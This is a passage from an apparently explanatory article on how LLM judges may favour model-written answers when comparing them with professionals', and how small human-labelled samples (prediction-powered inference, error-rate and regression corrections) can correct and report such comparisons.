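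If models' answers had higher marks in the training data, PrecepTron could have learned the shortcut of rewarding their style. Buckley and colleagues tested for this on the landmark cases by training a second version on clinicians' answers alone and comparing the two versions' marks on new answers. They found no evidence of the shortcut.

The test addresses the right question, but it covers only one of the five tasks and only what PrecepTron learned in training. Both versions began as Qwen3 32B, so if Qwen already favoured model-written text, both could have kept that preference. A separate check found that the three frontier judges didn't systematically favour their own answers, but it used only model-written answers, so it can't show how the judges treat clinicians' answers.

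A more direct test would measure the judge's average error separately for human-written and model-written answers. Buckley and colleagues have published 7,395 of the scores and suggest using them to check whether the judge favors model-written answers. The published scores may be the most useful part of the project for anyone studying source bias.

PrecepTron also re-marked the answers from five published studies, and the main findings held, including that OpenAI's o1 diagnosed emergency patients about as well as internal medicine doctors. This is good evidence that PrecepTron can stand in for the physicians who trained it. It doesn't independently confirm the findings, because PrecepTron learned from some of the same physicians' scores and would repeat any bias they had.

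A rubric can also favour one source even when the judge applies it exactly as a physician would. In one test, GPT-5 saw only the first 30 tokens of a landmark case, which described a 63-year-old woman with worsening fatigue. The model suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. The patient had pernicious anaemia, but PrecepTron gave GPT-5 at least 80% of the points, because the rubric gives points for well-structured reasoning as well as for the right diagnosis. A clinician who names the correct disease in one line could score lower. Human graders using the same rubric would produce the same result, so comparing the judge's scores with theirs wouldn't reveal the problem.

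### Which claims of parity rest on human graders

The claims differ most in who marked each source.

| Comparison | Who marked the professionals | Who marked the models |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval*, main results | Experts in the occupation | Experts in the occupation |
| Medical studies in GRAND-ROUNDS | Physicians | Physicians |
| The same medical studies, re-marked | PrecepTron | PrecepTron |
| HealthBench Professional | A judge using doctors' rubrics | A judge using doctors' rubrics |
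| Brazilian bar exam | Examiners | o1 |

The main *GDPval* results and the original medical studies don't depend on a judge model, so judge bias can't affect them. They can still be wrong if the graders recognised the models' style or the professionals worked under unusual conditions. A biased judge could easily change such a result. In *GDPval*, experts preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time. Ignoring ties, a judge with a source bias of b = 0.45 would raise that to 50%, and GPT-5 would appear to have reached parity. *GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which is too low to rule out a bias of that size.

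HealthBench Professional uses a judge to score both doctors' and models' answers, so the judge can distort the gap between them only by treating the two groups differently. In the bar exam study, the judge's general leniency or strictness can also distort the gap.

Human review of a model's answers alone doesn't show how the model compares with professionals. OpenAI says doctors rated 99.6% of ChatGPT for Clinicians' responses safe and accurate in tests covering 6,924 conversations, according to The Decoder. But the graders weren't rating doctors' answers to the same questions, so we can't tell whether doctors would have scored higher or lower.

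## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Developers usually can't afford to have people compare every pair of answers, but they can have people compare a small sample, measure how far the judge's win rate is from the human one, and use the difference to correct the judge's win rate on the rest. Each pair in the sample has to contain one human-written and one model-written answer, because source bias cancels out when both answers come from the same source.

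### Prediction-powered inference

The simplest such correction is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Count a verdict as 1 if the model's answer wins and 0 if the professional's does. Then

corrected win rate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled pairs.

Suppose a judge compares a model's answers with professionals' on 5,000 pairs and picks the model's 73% of the time. The developer draws another 200 pairs at random from the same pool, and both the judge and people compare them. On these, the judge picks the model's answer 74% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. The corrected win rate is

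73% + (52% − 74%) = 51%.

The random draw matters because the 22-point difference may not apply to the other 5,000 pairs if people label only the ones that look easy. The method also corrects only the average. It can't identify which of the judge's 3,650 verdicts for the model were wrong, so it doesn't correct the individual labels that a reward model would learn from.

The corrected figure can be less precise than the human labels alone. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 40% of the labelled pairs. Together with the two win rates, that fixes all four counts:

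| | Judge picks the model's answer | Judge picks the professional's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People pick the model's answer | 86 | 18 |
| People pick the professional's answer | 62 | 34 |

The difference between the two verdicts is −1 on 62 pairs, +1 on 18 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.40 − 0.22² = 0.35, larger than the variance of the human verdicts, 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.25. The corrected rate therefore has a standard error of 4.2 points. The 200 human labels alone give 52% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the developer would have had a more precise estimate without the judge. For PPI to help here, the judge and people would have to disagree on fewer than about 29% of the pairs.

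Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected win rate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled pairs).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on the covariance between the two sets of verdicts, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

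λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)],

where n is the number of labelled pairs and N the number in the large set. In the example, both pick the model's answer in 43% of pairs, so the covariance is 0.43 − 0.52 × 0.74 = 0.045. The judge's variance is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19, and λ comes to about 0.23. The corrected win rate is 51.8%.

With large samples, the tuned version is never less precise than the human labels alone, but here it is barely more precise. Its standard error is 3.46 points, against 3.53 without the judge, so the judge's 5,000 verdicts improve precision as much as eight or nine extra human labels would. They add so little because they only weakly predict people's choices. The judge picks the model's answer in 83% of the pairs where people do and in 65% of the pairs where they don't.

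### How many labels a judge can save

More judge verdicts wouldn't help much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The limit covers every unbiased method that uses yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of labels, and the tuned version of PPI comes as close to it as any such method can. In the example, ρ² is 0.043, so the limit is 1.04. Two hundred labels could count for at most 209, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

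Their best-known result is that a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. It holds when the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. This condition is meant to describe a judge that is weaker than the model it evaluates, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. The example doesn't meet the condition, because agreement is 60% and the model's win rate is only 52%. The general formula still applies, and it gives a much tighter limit of 1.04 times the number of labels.

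For a contest that both people and the judge split evenly, the formula gives these limits:

| Agreement between judge and people | ρ² | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 208 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 238 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 313 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 392 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 556 |

If we ignore ties and assume each side wins half the comparisons, *GDPval*'s automated grader, with its 65.7% agreement, could make a set of expert labels as informative as a set about 11% larger. A second expert with unlimited time, at 70.8% agreement, could raise that gain to only about 21%. When people disagree this much, most of the uncertainty comes from their differing opinions, which no judge can remove.

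Dorner and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 as the judge on MT-bench, the limit came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the limit exceeded 2 only when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. They also report that earlier projects using PPI rarely gained more than 50%.

A judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is much easier than writing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the cap on savings rises from a factor of 2 to 4. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no also helped in experiments. Neither helps much when comparing a professional's report with a model's, where judging may take an expert an hour.

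### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses two rates from the labelled pairs. *Sensitivity* is the share of pairs won by the model, according to people, that the judge also gives to the model, which is 86/104 = 83% in the example. *Specificity* is the same share for the professional's wins, 34/96 = 35%. The correction is

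(judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.73 + 0.354 − 1) / (0.827 + 0.354 − 1) = 46%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula, which puts the standard error at about 18 percentage points.

The estimate is unstable because the formula's denominator, known as *Youden's index*, is small. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. Here it is 0.18, so the correction multiplies any fluctuation in the judge's win rate by more than five. That rate differed by 1 point between the two sets of pairs, which moved the estimate by 5.5 points, from 52% to 46%. In the earlier example of a judge that chooses independently of the raters, the index is 0 and the formula is undefined.

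PPI assumes that the labelled pairs resemble the rest. The error-rate correction still works if people prefer the model's answer in 30% of the labelled pairs and 60% of the others, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee, Zeng and colleagues chose it for this reason.

This correction needs an accurate judge. Based on their estimated error rates on Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the average bias in six models' win rates, but its 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. When two models are evenly matched, a judge that is right 85% of the time, both on pairs the first model wins and on pairs it loses, makes the corrected estimate only as precise as human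 labels alone. With tuned PPI (PPI++), the same judge improves precision about as much as nearly doubling the number of human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) for the same conclusion, that PPI++ is more efficient than this correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

### Why each source needs its own error rates

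Researchers also use a judge's error rates to correct pointwise verdicts, such as pass or fail. A benchmark then has separate pass rates for professionals and models, and the judge may make different mistakes on each group's answers.

In an invented example, 60% of the answers from each source are good. The judge passes 95% of the good ones from either source. It wrongly passes 10% of the professionals' bad answers and 30% of the models', perhaps because a model's mistakes are better written. A developer could correct the results in several ways:

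| Error rates used | Professionals | Models | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 69.0% | 8.0 points |
| One set, from both sources combined | 54.7% | 65.3% | 10.7 points |
| One set, from models' answers only | 47.7% | 60.0% | 12.3 points |
| A separate set for each source | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |

A shared correction makes the false lead larger, because it divides the judge's unequal treatment by Youden's index. Only the separate rates remove it.

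Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the error in any such gap as the bias in one group minus the bias in the other, where

bias = (false passes × share of bad answers) − (false fails × share of good answers).

The bias is 0.30 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 9 points for the models and 0.10 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 1 point for the professionals, and the difference is the 8-point lead. Even with equal error rates, the judge makes the gap look smaller than it is if one source writes more good answers, because the same rates then produce a different bias for each source.

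Crayton tested the idea on prompts rather than sources. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six different prompts, and an automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. On 288 responses the scorer had a high F1 score (a summary of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.916, but its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. The groups behind these rates were small, and the overall variation wasn't statistically significant. The evidence was clearer in 300 matched cases, where the gap between two prompts was 9.3 points using the scorer's labels and 2.3 using a reference rater's. The reference rater was another language model, so the study shows how unequal errors distort a gap but not what gap human raters would have found.

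Estimating separate error rates takes many labels. With 48 labelled responses per prompt, Crayton's correction for one gap had a 95% interval from −15 to +20 points, too wide to use. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates would take about 292 responses per prompt that contain no unsupported claim. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected results separately for each product catalogue. One catalogue had only 3 labelled items of the rarer kind, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

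Error rates borrowed from a source that already has labels may not hold for one that doesn't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from different reviewers of scientific papers. It estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity on labelled pairs that were built around AI reviews and included none from two human reviewers. It then applied the same rates to human–human pairs, which the paper describes as "a plausible but untested assumption". A few dozen labels on human–human pairs would have given at least a rough check.

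*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation, and one version allows these rates to vary between kinds of output. Human-written and model-written answers could be treated as separate kinds, but each would still need its own human labels.

### Fitting a term for the source

Regression offers another way to use the same labels, by estimating the source term b. Treating all the pairs as one contest, b is the difference between the judge's log odds and people's:

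b = log(0.74/0.26) − log(0.52/0.48) = 1.046 − 0.080 = 0.966.

The judge's 73% on the large set has log odds of 0.995. Subtracting b leaves 0.029, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%. The methods compare as follows on the same data:

| Method | Model's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 73% | 0.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 52% | 3.5 points |
| PPI | 51% | 4.2 points |
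| Tuned PPI | 52% | 3.5 points |
| Source term, b | 51% | 4.8 points |
| Error rates | 46% | 18 points |

The uncorrected judge has by far the largest error, even though its standard error is by far the smallest. A narrow interval around a judge's win rate shows only that the win rate would change little if the benchmark had sampled different questions.

Regression is less precise than tuned PPI here, but it lets a developer allow b to vary with the subject, or add terms for length and layout to measure how much of the bias they account for. For pointwise scores, the equivalent is to regress the judge's error (its score minus the human score) on the source of the answer. Answers to the same question tend to share errors, so the standard errors will usually be too small unless the analysis groups answers by question, as Crayton did.

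The two approaches can also be combined, because Angelopoulos and colleagues extend PPI to logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression. A benchmark could in principle fit its whole scale to human preferences this way, using the judge's verdicts to add precision. Standard PPI assumes independent observations, so pairs that share a question or an answer would need extra care.

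### Why an old correction may fail on a new model

Developers would like to pay for human labels once and reuse the correction for each new model. Subtracting a fixed number of points can fail even if the judge's bias never changes. If people pick a new model's answers 88% of the time and b is still 0.966, the judge picks them 95% of the time. Subtracting the old 22 points gives 73%, which is 15 points too low. The regression correctly gives 88% because it assumes the bias is constant in log odds, not percentage points.

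But b can change too. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, it was 1.6 for GPT-3.5's descriptions and 2.7 for GPT-4's. The judges chose GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time. Correcting that rate with the b fitted to GPT-3.5's descriptions would have lowered it to 62%, and subtracting the 37-point gap between judges and people for GPT-3.5's descriptions would have lowered it to 52%. Both corrected rates would still have put GPT-4's descriptions ahead, but people chose them only 36% of the time.

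The same happens with error rates. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers and had Mistral Large judge whether each response was correct.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | – |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
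| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's responses, with a Youden's index of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made an already wrong result much worse. Tuned PPI correctly identified which model was better but overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

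Fiedler recommends checking Youden's index for each model, and the difference between the two indices, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, these figures clearly indicated a problem. In maths they looked much better, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost level. Good figures for old models are therefore weak grounds for skipping new labels, especially when the scores are close.

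Fiedler's two models are both chatbots of similar size. A professional and a new model differ more from each other than those two do, and the set of professional answers also changes if the benchmark adds new tasks. A cautious developer would label a fresh sample of cross-source pairs for each model that matters to a published claim, and keep the old labels to check whether the judge's behaviour has changed.

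### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Most of its requirements for graders would suit any benchmark. It doesn't require separate results for human-written and model-written answers, because it wasn't written for judges that score both, but that requirement would be easy to add.

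| Subject | What STREAM asks for | What to add for mixed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed | Whether the same people graded both sources, and their agreement on human-written answers, model-written answers and cross-source pairs |
| Judge model | The base model, any modifications, the grading process, and whether anyone compared it with human or other automated graders | The judge's agreement with people on the same three groups, both win rates on the labelled cross-source pairs, and any link between the judge and the models it scores |
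| Human baseline | Who the people were, how the developer recruited them, how they performed and how their test differed from the models' | Their time, tools and length limits, and whether they knew the rubric |
| Uncertainty | The number of test items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty | The number of labelled cross-source pairs, how the developer chose them, and an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction |

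Comparing a judge with other automated graders satisfies STREAM's wording but can't reveal a bias that they all share. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, describe checks that need no human labels, such as comparing a judge with other judges and looking for family preference. They use these checks only to narrow the list of candidates. In the final stage, which they propose but haven't carried out, experts grade the answers independently, and a judge stays if it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. When the answers come from both humans and models, that stage should also compare average scores by source.

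A report should state whether the human raters could see who wrote each answer, whether the judge could, and whether the raters could see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls raters toward the judge. Labels collected this way make the judge look more accurate than it is and the correction too small. If the raters guessed afterwards who wrote each answer, the report should state how often they were right.

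The developer should report the length policy in the same detail, including any word limit, whether it applied to both sources, and any deduction for long answers. Deducting points for length after the correction penalises the models twice if the human verdicts have already moved the win rate toward what people prefer. The developer should therefore apply any deduction or style control to the judge's verdicts, on both labelled and unlabelled pairs, before correcting the result with the human labels.

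The report should name the correction method and give the uncorrected figure beside the corrected one. In the example, the corrected win rate ranges from 46% to 52% depending on the method, so the developer should choose a method before seeing the results. A full statement for that example could read: "The judge preferred the model's answers in 73% of 5,000 comparisons with professionals. On 200 other randomly chosen pairs, the judge preferred the model's answers 74% of the time, and blinded experts preferred them 52% of the time. After correction with tuned PPI, the model's win rate is 52%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 59%."
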